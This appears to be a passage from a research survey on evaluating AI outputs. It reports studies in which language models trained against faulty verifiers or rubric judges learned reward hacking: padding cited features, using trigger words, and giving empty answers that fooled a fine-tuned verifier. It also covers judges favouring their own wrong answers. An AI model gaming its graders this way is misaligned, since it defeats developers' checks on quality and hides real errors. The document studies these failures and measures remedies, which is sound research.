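| None | 93.6 | 59.8 | 16.6 | 89.6 | 81.6 | 28.5 |
| Online judge | 98.1 | 64.7 | 17.4 | 94.3 | 86.0 | 35.5 |
| Arbiter's verdict and script | 92.5 | 65.9 | 13.4 | 96.8 | 84.1 | 35.8 |
| Arbiter's verdict and diagnosis | 100.0 | 69.0 | 20.1 | 95.4 | 89.2 | 39.1 |

Arbiter's verdict and diagnosis beat the online judge in all six columns, although the online judge's verdicts were far more reliable. The margins were only 1 to 4 points, and the comparison did not equalise computing time. Revision without feedback produced more than half the total gain in five columns and about 45 per cent in the sixth, so much of the benefit came from having more attempts, as in the resampling experiments.

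The diagnosis also helped more than the script in five of the six columns. He, Chen and colleagues found that short failing inputs helped in program repair, but here the generator received the script's source code and had to work out the input from it.

Arbiter has an advantage over an online judge when official submissions are limited. At the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, contestants could submit up to 50 solutions per problem. In a simulation under that limit, GPT-OSS-120B had an expected score of 385 with Arbiter's feedback, above the 361 required for a gold medal, and 335 with the online judge's feedback. Arbiter's reviews did not count as submissions, so the generator could correct many programs before using a submission.

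### Judging edited drawings

Many visual tasks have no exact test. Reux, Acher and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition*, studied edits to code in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams. For example, a model told to remove the teeth from a drawing of a shark might remove the fins instead. Eight people rated the edited drawings, and the researchers compared these ratings with the verdicts of several judges.

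The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash with access to both the code and the images, accepted 95 per cent of the perfect edits, but only 71 per cent of the edits it accepted were perfect. Its F1 score, which combines those two percentages, was 0.815, not far above the 0.751 achieved by accepting every edit in a similar set. Judges that used extra tools to measure colours, shapes and positions did no better. Those tools relied on another model to find the objects in the picture, so they could also make mistakes.

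The value of the feedback depended on the generator. A small Qwen model made 20 to 24 perfect edits out of 100 at first. After up to four revisions, it made 33 to 36 with Gemini's written feedback and 28 to 30 with only a score or a fixed sentence saying that the edit had not been applied, so roughly half the gain did not require feedback that explained the error.

As a generator, Gemini began with about 75 perfect edits and gained little from written feedback. The fixed sentence made its results worse because Gemini kept changing drawings that were already right. Gemini did best, with up to 85 perfect edits, when an evaluator compared each drawing with versions that people had approved and stopped the revisions at the right time. Developers don't normally have such versions, but the result suggests that a strong generator benefits more from accurate decisions about when to accept its work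 than from advice.

Reux and colleagues also read 138 examples of feedback and the revisions that followed. The feedback that led to perfect edits located the problem precisely, specified what the generator should change, covered every remaining problem and kept to the original instruction. This pattern was observed rather than tested in an experiment, so it cannot show which of these qualities matters most.

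### Combining programs and judges

A program can check each answer first, and a judge can then reconsider the ones the program rejects. This can recover right answers in unusual notation, but the judge may also accept wrong answers that the program had caught. With the MATH-500 figures above, the judge would accept 33.6 per cent of the wrong answers. Even if it recovered every right answer, J would fall from 0.90 to 0.66. To improve J, the judge would have to accept fewer than 10.4 per cent of the wrong answers. *TinyV* uses a small model trained to reconsider rejected answers, but Gupta and Joshi point out that its false-positive rate is unreported.

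Requiring both evaluators to accept an answer would not help here either, since the program already rejects every wrong answer and the judge would only add false negatives. Requiring both makes more sense when they miss different faults. *R2E-Gym* (2025) combines test execution with a model that scores a coding agent's run without executing the code. The researchers found that the scoring model relied more on the agent's written thoughts than on the final patch, and in one case it approved a wrong patch. Tests aren't affected by the agent's written thoughts but miss faults on inputs they don't cover, so the two should often make different mistakes.

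A language model can also write checks that a program then runs to judge outputs. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) starts with outputs labelled as good or bad. A language model writes several sets of short Python checks, reads examples of false positives and false negatives, identifies loopholes and overly strict rules, and revises the checks. After 20 rounds, the system keeps the best set of one to six checks.

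The largest improvement was on a test of function calling, where GPT-5.4's checks rose from an F1 score of 30.1 to 85.1 out of 100 on the labelled outputs that guided the search. But on another model's outputs for the same tasks, those checks scored 49.7, no better than the set they started from. Other checks transferred well, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro's checks for instruction following, which scored 81.5 on the original outputs and 79.5 on the other model's.

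Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also let GPT-4.1 run the best checks on its drafts before answering. Accuracy rose by 17.0 points on instruction following, 6.6 on competition mathematics, 3.9 on programming and 1.6 on function calling. They did not test having the model review its drafts without the checks, so some of the gain may come from the extra review. The checks are not fully deterministic, because a language model first extracts their inputs, such as the final answer.

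Code repair allows a stricter combination, in which a language model proposes a new test that is kept only if, when run, it passes on the official fix and fails on the wrong patch. Rajan used this rule to produce working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in one set of training data. Even many bad tests do no harm, because the rule discards them.

### Matching evaluators to failure categories

The table applies this evidence to the running example's categories and some others. The entries for programs rest mostly on direct audits, but the advice on arguments and tone is more tentative because there is seldom an agreed correct verdict to audit a judge against.

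| Failure category | Suitable evaluator | Useful feedback | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length limit broken | Counting program | Current and required length | Counts words by a different convention |
| Wrong format | Parser or conformance checker | The broken rule and its location | Accepts a valid format with the wrong content |
| Missing fixed item, such as an address | String search | The missing item | Rejects an acceptable rewording |
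| Missing content that can take many forms, such as an apology | Judge with yes-or-no criteria | The omission | Accepts a vague mention |
| Factual error, with a trusted source | Program that compares extracted values | The value found and the value expected | Extracts the wrong value |
| Factual error, without a trusted source | Person, or judge with a search tool | The doubtful claim and the evidence | Accepts a plausible falsehood |
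| Wrong mathematical answer | Answer checker, with a strict judge for rejected answers | The verdict | Rejects unusual notation |
| Software bug | Tests, with a judge that searches for failing inputs | A short failing input and a diagnosis | Misses faults on untested inputs |
| Invalid proof | Proof checker, with a person to check the formal statement | The step that fails | Certifies the wrong statement |
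| Visual fault | Judge that sees the image and the code | The object and the change it needs | Accepts an imperfect result |
| Weak argument or unsuitable tone | Judge with a rubric, checked against people's ratings | The passage and the reason | Accepts too much, or favours its own writing |

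## Training runs against evaluators with known faults

Audits use fixed outputs, but a model's outputs change during training. To see what a model learns from a faulty evaluator, researchers train it on that evaluator's scores while a more reliable evaluator grades the same outputs without affecting the reward. If the faulty evaluator's scores rise while the more reliable evaluator's scores fall, the model is reward hacking.

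### Seven faulty evaluators and an exact one

The more reliable evaluator is usually another language model, which makes mistakes of its own. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task for which a program can compute the true reward.

The task is to explain the decisions of an access policy, a list of rules that allows or blocks an AI agent's use of a tool. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and whether the message contains personal data. These features can combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a program to work out the decision for every one and so find every minimal sufficient reason for a decision. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, but would not if any value were removed from the set.

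The model writes two to four sentences explaining a decision, and the reward depends on which features it cites. Precision, P, is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason. Recall, R, is the largest share of any one minimal sufficient reason's features that the explanation cites. The reward is 2PR/(P + R), minus penalties for excessive length and for naming the wrong decision. One explanation cited eight features when only three mattered, so it had a precision of 0.375, a recall of 1 and a reward of 0.55.

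Each faulty evaluator changes one part of this calculation. Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 150 steps against each one, then measured the true reward on 96 requests under policies the model had not seen in training. Before training, the model's true reward was 0.731. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two training runs.

| Evaluator | Fault | Final true reward | Steps with no signal |
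|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | None | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Verdict only | Checks only that the explanation names the right decision | 0.714 | 137 |
| Sufficiency | Checks whether the cited features guarantee the decision | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Recall only | Ignores precision | 0.692 | 75 |
| Noise, 15 per cent | Misreads at random which features are cited | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 |
| Coarse categories | Treats related features as the same | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
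| Outdated policy | Lacks one rule | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| LLM judge | Uses a language model to identify the cited features | 0.865 | 26 |

The sufficiency evaluator cannot detect padding, because adding irrelevant features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient. In the first run, its score was 0.940 at the end of training, while the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to cite more features without writing more words, so a length check would have missed the problem. The recall-only evaluator uses a different formula but also does not penalize padding, and the model exploited it in the same way.

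The verdict-only evaluator failed for a different reason. Almost every explanation gave the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps all eight explanations in a group earned the same reward, and the model had nothing to learn from in those steps. The reported score was a perfect 1.000, but the true reward ended slightly below where it started.

The evaluators that used coarse categories, an outdated policy or an LLM judge did little harm. They gave some wrong scores but usually ranked explanations in the right order, and training relies on comparisons within a group. The LLM judge result is little evidence that a judge can safely grade whole answers, because it comes from a single run and Claude Haiku only identified which features an explanation mentioned. A program worked out which of those features mattered.

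With 15 per cent noise, the evaluator misread at least one of the ten features in about 80 per cent of explanations, and the model ended up worse than it began. Rad and colleagues' theory that random errors only slow learning is about flipped pass-or-fail verdicts, so it does not cover this noise, which distorts a graded score.

### Auditing an evaluator before training

Arunkumar and colleagues also tested whether they could identify the harmful evaluators without training a model. They wrote test explanations for 60 requests, some faithful, some incomplete, some padded with every feature and some citing only irrelevant ones. Then they measured two things:

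- Selection error is the probability that the evaluator prefers the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half.
- The signed gap is the evaluator's average score minus the true average. An evaluator is optimistic if the gap is positive and pessimistic if it is negative.

On the training policies, selection error was 0.45 for the verdict-only evaluator, 0.21 for sufficiency, 0.19 for recall only, 0.09 for the LLM judge and 0.04 for coarse categories. The evaluator with 15 per cent noise also had a selection error of 0.19, but it was pessimistic, while the sufficiency and recall-only evaluators were optimistic.

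The researchers summarised the results in a formula,

damage ≈ β × *s* × *u*,

where damage is the true reward lost compared with exact training, *s* is the selection error and *u* is the share of steps that give a signal. The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic evaluators and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547, or 0.207, and the measured damage was 0.204.

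This close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers fitted the formula after these runs had finished. The formula also fails when an evaluator gives almost no signal. If *u* is zero, the formula predicts no damage, but a model that never updates would stay at 0.731, while exact training reaches an average of 0.871. This helps explain why the formula predicted only about half the damage from the verdict-only evaluator.

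A second implementation was a fairer test. Across eight configurations, including a Phi model as well as Qwen, the sufficiency evaluator did damage in all ten runs, and in seven the damage exceeded two standard errors. Optimistic evaluators again did more harm than pessimistic ones with the same selection error. But the damage from the sufficiency evaluator was only 0.02 to 0.10, down from about 0.22 in the original implementation, and both constants fell to less than a third of their original values. A developer can therefore use the audit to identify dangerous evaluators, but not to predict how much they will reduce quality.

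The audit also needs test explanations whose true quality is known, including some with the right kinds of fault. If none had been padded, the sufficiency evaluator would have looked much safer. These results come from one narrow task, models of at most about 4 billion parameters and one training method. The researchers tried to repeat the training on 14 real access policies, but the policies were so easy that even exact rewards gave no signal in 85 of 150 steps.

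### A random error and a learnable one

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied adding and subtracting decimal numbers, a task that is simpler to grade. They added faults to a perfect checker, used it to train two models, and measured the models' accuracy on 500 new problems. Some faults were random, while others depended on the output, so the model could learn to trigger or avoid them.

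| Planted fault | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10 per cent of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output with a certain polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
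| Accepts any output that names a certain programming language | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors in the checker mostly delayed learning, though OLMo lost more than 13 points when it rejected half of the model's right answers. When false negatives followed a pattern the model could learn, it could avoid them, which limited the harm. For example, when the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and its accuracy kept improving.

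The checker accepted any answer that contained either trigger word, but one word harmed learning much more than the other. The polite word usually came before ordinary, mostly correct arithmetic. Once the model always used it, every answer earned the reward, so the model stopped improving. The programming language's name led the model to write code it could not run and then invent a result. Training reinforced this habit until the model could hardly do the task.

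Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with two measurements made before training, the trigger's frequency and its conditional advantage. The conditional advantage is the average advantage of outputs containing the trigger when a perfect checker assigns the rewards, so a positive value means these outputs are better than average. In further runs with dozens of three-word phrases, common phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse, while rare ones disappeared during training and did no harm. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually caused a plateau.

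A checker with a lower overall error rate could still produce a worse model. In one test, the checker accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the correct one. When the researchers limited these errors to one side, the checker accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but the trained models were worse, probably because the reward pushed their answers consistently too high or too low.

### The more accurate verifier failed

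The faults in those experiments were artificial. *From Accuracy to Robustness*, whose audit found that rule-based checkers rejected many right answers, also trained models against real mathematics verifiers. A rule-based checker graded each answer first, and in some runs a small language model regraded the answers that the checker had rejected. GPT-4o separately graded samples as a more reliable comparison.

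Using an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model as the second checker raised the trained model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks to 57.3, compared with 55.0 for rules alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the same small model to verify answers. On answers rejected by the rules, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62, so it should have provided better rewards.

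The model in training learned to exploit the fine-tuned verifier. After about 450 training iterations, the reward rose sharply but GPT-4o's grades did not, and they later fell steeply. Most of the exploits were answers with no content, such as a single symbol or a long stretch of meaningless text. The best version saved during training scored 55.6, hardly better than with rules alone, and later versions were worse. The fine-tuned verifier was more accurate on ordinary answers but easier to fool with some kinds of empty answer.

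One model-based verifier, which gave its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, did not have this weakness. Its grades stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. The researchers suggest that written reasoning gives a misleading answer more opportunity to influence the verdict.

### Which fault does training find first?

The ordinary verifier also accepted many empty answers in tests, yet the model in training did not exploit it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, explain this with a quantity they call exposure:

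exposure = answers per training step × how often the model produces a pattern × how often the judge accepts it.

Suppose the model produces 256 answers at each training step. If one answer in a thousand contains a pattern that the judge wrongly accepts 90 per cent of the time, about 0.2 answers per step earn a false reward. If 5 per cent of answers contain another pattern that the judge wrongly accepts only 30 per cent of the time, about 3.8 answers per step earn one. The second pattern is the greater danger, although it would rank lower in an audit of the judge alone.

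Lyu and colleagues measured exposure before training a small Qwen model against seven judges. The model exploited a judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in each of those 12 the first pattern to take over was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's false-positive rate alone identified that pattern in only 6. The experiment included both verifiers from the mathematics study. The model exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the ordinary one in one of three.

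All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, where an exploit is often the only accepted answer in its group. In a group of eight, a single accepted answer has an advantage of about +2.6, compared with about +0.6 for each accepted answer when six are accepted.

However, the researchers first had to teach the model the exploits by mixing them into its fine-tuning data. Only 19 of about 175,000 answers from the original model matched any of the 14 patterns, and without this preparation the model exploited no judge in 300 steps. The result is good evidence about which fault a model will exploit first, but not about how often models exploit faults in ordinary training. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) suggests that models also hack more when the same error works on many different tasks. This effect disappeared when each task had its own copy of the model.

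Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted preferences in a judge that graded written answers. The judge gave a bonus for a feature such as self-praise or certain words, and a copy of the judge without the bonus graded the same answers. A Qwen model exploited the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between training steps 68 and 478. It started sooner when the feature tended to accompany good answers, which fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that training can amplify such features even when they are rare. The model scored 42.8 on the medical benchmark HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

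### When the judge misapplies a rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied judges with no planted faults. They trained Qwen models to answer medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) marking each answer against a rubric. Three more capable models from different companies then marked the answers again.

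Every 25 steps, the researchers examined the criteria for which the training judge had just begun to give an answer credit. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three other judges rejected it. With a weak judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent in both subjects, with no upward trend.

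These figures count only new credits, so they are not ordinary false-positive rates. The share of wrong credits could rise as the model ran out of real improvements to make, even if the judge's behaviour did not change. But HealthBench scores suggest a real loss of quality. With the weak judge, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while with the stronger judge it was still improving at the end.

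The judges made three common kinds of mistake. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for something the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. The proportions of each kind were almost the same for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes.

### When the rubric itself is wrong

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a bad answer. Suppose the rubric for the library notice has the criterion "explains how to return books during the closure". If the judge accepts a notice that only mentions returns, it has made a mistake that a better judge could avoid. But if the notice explains returns properly and also invents a waiver of late fees, and no criterion forbids invented facts, the fault is in the rubric and a better judge would not fix it.

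Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three strong judges compare the original medical model with the version trained by the stronger judge, both with and without the rubric. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness.

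This may be because about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and only about 9 per cent was on criteria that penalise faults or require the judge to check whether the answer is true. During training, the share of the inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share they met of the other group fell slightly. A developer who writes criteria from a list of past omissions could easily create the same imbalance.

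The comparison is limited because all the judges were language models, each setting had only one training run, and the researchers did not test whether changing the balance of the rubrics would solve the problem. Asking the judges to rate conciseness may also have made them less tolerant of long answers. However, the loss of factual correctness is hard to attribute to the judges' stylistic preferences.

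### Exploitability matters more than the error rate

The broadest evidence is Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers. They conclude that the harm depends less on how often an evaluator is wrong than on whether the model can find and repeat what triggers the error. If the model cannot trigger them, even systematic errors tend to reduce accuracy only gradually or have a limited effect.

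The type of error also explains why some studies seem to contradict each other. One study reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 per cent with correct rewards. Another found that noisy data was destructive, but its wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes, so training rewarded errors the model was already likely to make.

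The survey's conclusion may not hold equally for all models. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and the models rarely had more than 32 billion parameters. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, but did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. One possible reason is that Qwen's training data included the benchmark's questions. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30 per cent of the rewards were reversed, yet it resisted reward hacking in an experiment where Qwen models of similar size did not. Results from Qwen may therefore overstate how well other models tolerate random errors and how readily they learn exploits.

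### How well remedies work

Most remedies address only one type of error. Gupta and Joshi reported the effects in the table, except for the last row, which comes from experiments by Egashira and colleagues.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust rewards for the false-negative rate | 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers | Failed when wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes |
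| Have an ordinary model recheck answers that rules reject | 2.3 points, for 25.7 per cent more training time | A fine-tuned model in the same role was exploitable |
| Fine-tune the judge on known exploits | False positives fell from an average of 655 to 42 per run, and all eight collapses were prevented | The judge still accepted 9 to 31 per cent of newly found exploits |
| Repair the 18 weakest test suites | Removed about half of the rewards for wrong programs | Helps only with the suites that were checked |
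| Strengthen the graders of agent tasks | Successful exploits fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent | Tested mostly outside training |
| Penalise answers when the model's internal activity resembles a known shortcut | Hacking fell from 99.9 to 24.9 per cent of answers | Tested on one exploit, and requires access to the model's internals |
| Use a perfect checker at regular intervals | Every tenth step largely prevented plateaus | Preventing collapse required it every second step |

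A model that is blocked from using one exploit may switch to another. This happened in all four of Lyu and colleagues' runs in which a fixed rule rejected one pattern. Exposure correctly predicted the replacement in three of the four, so a developer could use it to decide which faults to fix together.

Developers can also look for such faults before training. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, generated wrong answers designed to pass simple checkers, then added stricter rules one at a time. For code, ignoring printed output cut the false-positive rate from 55 to 26 per cent, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero. Ray planted the bugs, trained no language model and measured the rates only on the generated cases, so the results show which rules fixed particular faults, but not how safe a real checker would be.

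Developers can use a measurement taken during training to decide when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely the model would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric unprompted. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the three stronger judges gave their highest scores. The weak judges' own scores kept rising until near the end of training, so they didn't indicate when to stop. But the difference only shows how well the model has learned to meet the rubric, so it cannot detect a bad rubric. With the stronger medical judge, the difference was still shrinking at the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

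Detecting false positives requires some information from outside the training loop. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that a complete record of training does not help detect wrong answers that the verifier accepted. The paper proposes independently checking a sample of answers and using the results to correct the direction of training. This reduced hacking and increased correctness in contextual bandits, simple learning problems in which each choice earns an immediate reward.

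## Experiments in which a model grades its own output

Suppose a model writes 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, and repairs every error a grader catches. The loop stops once the grader accepts all 100 answers, so it always reports 100 successes. If an independent grader catches 80 per cent of the errors, 6 wrong answers remain and the true figure is 94. If the grader tends to miss the same errors as the generator and catches only half, 15 remain and the true figure is 85.

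Another round of checking makes the difference larger. A second independent grader would catch about 5 of the remaining 6 errors. A second pass by the grader with the shared blind spots might catch none of the remaining 15, because it tends to miss those errors.

A model that grades its own output is likely to miss the mistakes it made when generating it. If it misread "13 June" as "3 June" while writing the library notice, it may misread the date again while checking. The generator and the grader then have correlated errors, which means they fail on the same tasks more often than expected by chance. Self-preference is a separate problem, in which a judge scores an answer higher because it wrote it. Both problems let wrong answers through, but they need different remedies, so researchers have tried to distinguish them.

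### Measuring self-preference against the correct answer

A judge that votes for its own answers 80 per cent of the time is not biased if its answers really are better 80 per cent of the time. To measure bias, an experimenter has to know which answer is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, have a judge compare its own answer with another model's answer to the same question. They define

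bias = SP − Acc,

where SP is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer, and Acc is the share of questions on which its own answer is better. The same quantity can be written as

bias = (1 − Acc) × H − Acc × (1 − L).

Here H is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse, and L is the same probability when that answer is better. The first term measures votes the judge gave its own answer undeservedly, and the second measures votes its answer deserved but did not get.

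Suppose the judge's answer is better on 70 of 100 questions. The judge chooses its own answer on 90% of those 70 (L = 0.9) and on 50% of the 30 where its answer is worse (H = 0.5). It therefore wrongly favors itself on 15 questions and wrongly favors the other answer on 7, so the bias is 0.15 − 0.07 = 0.08. If L fell to about 0.79, the bias would be zero, but the judge would still choose its own answer half the time when that answer was worse. Researchers therefore concentrate on H, the harmful part.

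### Why stronger models vote for themselves

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested 11 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families as judges on mathematics, factual questions and programming. Every judge compared its own answers with answers from the same seven models. Each comparison ran twice, with the order of the answers swapped, because judges can favour an answer for its position.

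Models that solved more problems voted for their own answers more often, but they were also more accurate judges. The correlation between accuracy at solving and accuracy at judging ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 across the three subjects. When Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own answer in mathematics comparisons where exactly one answer was right, its answer was the right one 96.6 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models prefer their own answers mostly because those answers are better.

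The 96.6 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a judge that always voted for itself would also score highly if its opponents were usually wrong. Cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right are more revealing. In those cases, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer 86 per cent of the time in mathematics and 73 per cent of the time on factual questions. In both subjects, stronger models generally chose their own wrong answers more often than weaker models did.

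A stronger model can still be the better choice for a loop. If a model made only 10 errors in 100 answers and accepted 86 per cent of those errors when grading itself, about 9 would remain, fewer than the 15 in the opening example. But self-grading would have removed only about one error, so the low error count would be due almost entirely to the first draft.

### Another model's wrong answer as a control

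A judge that could not solve a problem may also be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one. If it guesses between its own wrong answer and a correct one, it will pick its own half the time, which looks like strong self-preference even though authorship did not affect its choice.

To test whether a judge prefers its own wrong answers because it wrote them, Roytburg and colleagues replace each one with another model's wrong answer to the same question and keep the opposing answer the same. If the judge votes for the replacement just as often, its preference doesn't depend on who wrote the answer. They measure self-preference as the rate at which the judge votes for its own answer minus the rate at which it votes for the replacement.

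They applied this control to the designs of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in total. On average, it accounted for 89.6 per cent of the apparent self-preference, and only about half of the results remained statistically significant. The table shows how much the judges differed.

| Judge and task | Probability of voting for its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer |
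|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, factual questions | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

The average reduction hides the most biased judges because it includes judges that favoured their own wrong answers less than other models' wrong answers, which count as reductions of more than 100 per cent. For Qwen2.5-72B, about a third of the apparent bias remained after the control in both subjects, although the mathematics result rests on only 20 questions. Roytburg and colleagues therefore identified a large measurement error, but some larger models still seem to favour their own work.

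A replacement answer might be more obviously wrong than the judge's own, which would exaggerate the self-preference that remains. To check, the researchers repeated the analysis using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar but less precise.

The control tests only for self-preference. A judge that accepts wrong answers no matter who wrote them shows no self-preference, but in a developer's feedback loop it will still accept its own wrong answers. Hiding the author's identity would not help with those errors, but a more capable judge might.

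### Self-preference on single rubric items

A judge has less room for taste when it marks one yes-or-no criterion at a time than when it chooses between two answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether marking this way also removes self-preference. Twelve models acted as both generators and judges on three benchmarks. On two of these, IFEval and LiveCodeBench, a program could determine the correct mark. IFEval used criteria such as "no commas". In LiveCodeBench, each criterion was a software test, and the judge had to say whether the generated code would pass it.

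For each judge, the researchers measured how often it marked a criterion as met when the answer had failed it. They then divided the judge's rate for its own answers by its rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The table gives the ratio for the largest model or models in each family.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
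| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two were statistically significant. The programming results are much clearer. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97 per cent of its marks correct, but it was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when the program was its own.

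A strong model's mistakes may be subtler and harder for any judge to catch. To account for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all twelve judges had marked them. GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 within the three harder groups and was zero in the easiest. GPT-oss-120B's ratio was 1.1 in the hardest group, which is consistent with no self-preference there. Subtle mistakes therefore explain part of the effect, but not all of GPT-5's self-preference.

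These ratios still combine favouritism with shared misunderstandings, because the experiment did not compare each wrong program with another with the same mistake. GPT-oss-120B was even more lenient towards GPT-5's failed programs, with a ratio of 9.0, than towards its own. Shared or subtle errors explain that more easily than a preference for its own writing.

HealthBench has no exact answers, so the researchers used the majority verdict of five large models as the reference. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, they found that GPT-5 gave its own medical answers more than 4 extra points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B gave its own nearly 11. A 4-point margin could change the ranking of leading models. Self-preference was stronger for criteria that penalise faults and for topics such as communication and emergency referrals than for criteria about following instructions. The Llama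 judges were harsher on their own answers.

On IFEval, self-preference was significantly more severe when judges picked the better of two answers than when they used a rubric. It was about the same with a rubric as with a single overall score.

### Length, familiarity and self-recognition

Pombal and colleagues examined three possible causes of self-preference, starting with length. On HealthBench and LiveCodeBench, self-preference grew as the judge's own answers got longer, perhaps because longer answers are harder to check.

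Another theory is that judges favor text with low perplexity, meaning text to which they assign high probability. A model's own output usually has low perplexity. If this fully explained self-preference, the effect would disappear when texts of similar perplexity were compared. Among the texts with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was only 1.03 on HealthBench but still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench.

In the last test, the researchers asked nine judges whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for a judge's own programs that it recognised and 0.72 for those it did not. This fits the idea that recognition causes favouritism, but a judge might instead be more likely to identify a program as its own because it already rates the program as correct.

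### How often different models make the same mistake

Using a different model as judge removes self-preference in the narrow sense, but the two models may still make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this overlap with a version of kappa, the chance-corrected measure of agreement used earlier for human annotators. Here, the agreement expected by chance is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. If two independent models each answer 70 per cent of four-option questions correctly, both will be right on 49 per cent of questions and pick the same wrong option on another 3 per cent, for a total agreement of 52 per cent. If two models with those accuracies actually agree on 76 per cent, they exceed chance by 24 of a possible 48 points, so their similarity is 0.5. The full measure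 also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

Nine judges then marked written answers from other models as right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its family, as correct, and 67 per cent of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama was more accurate, scoring 51 per cent to Qwen2.5-7B's 41. All nine judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, including models from other families, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. The correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65.

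In a comparison of 130 models in five bands of ability, with each model measured only against models from other developers, the more capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions accounted for little of this trend. The models date from early 2025 or earlier and the tests were multiple choice, so the result may not carry over to long answers from current systems. If it does, an outside judge will become less independent just as the remaining errors become harder for people to find.

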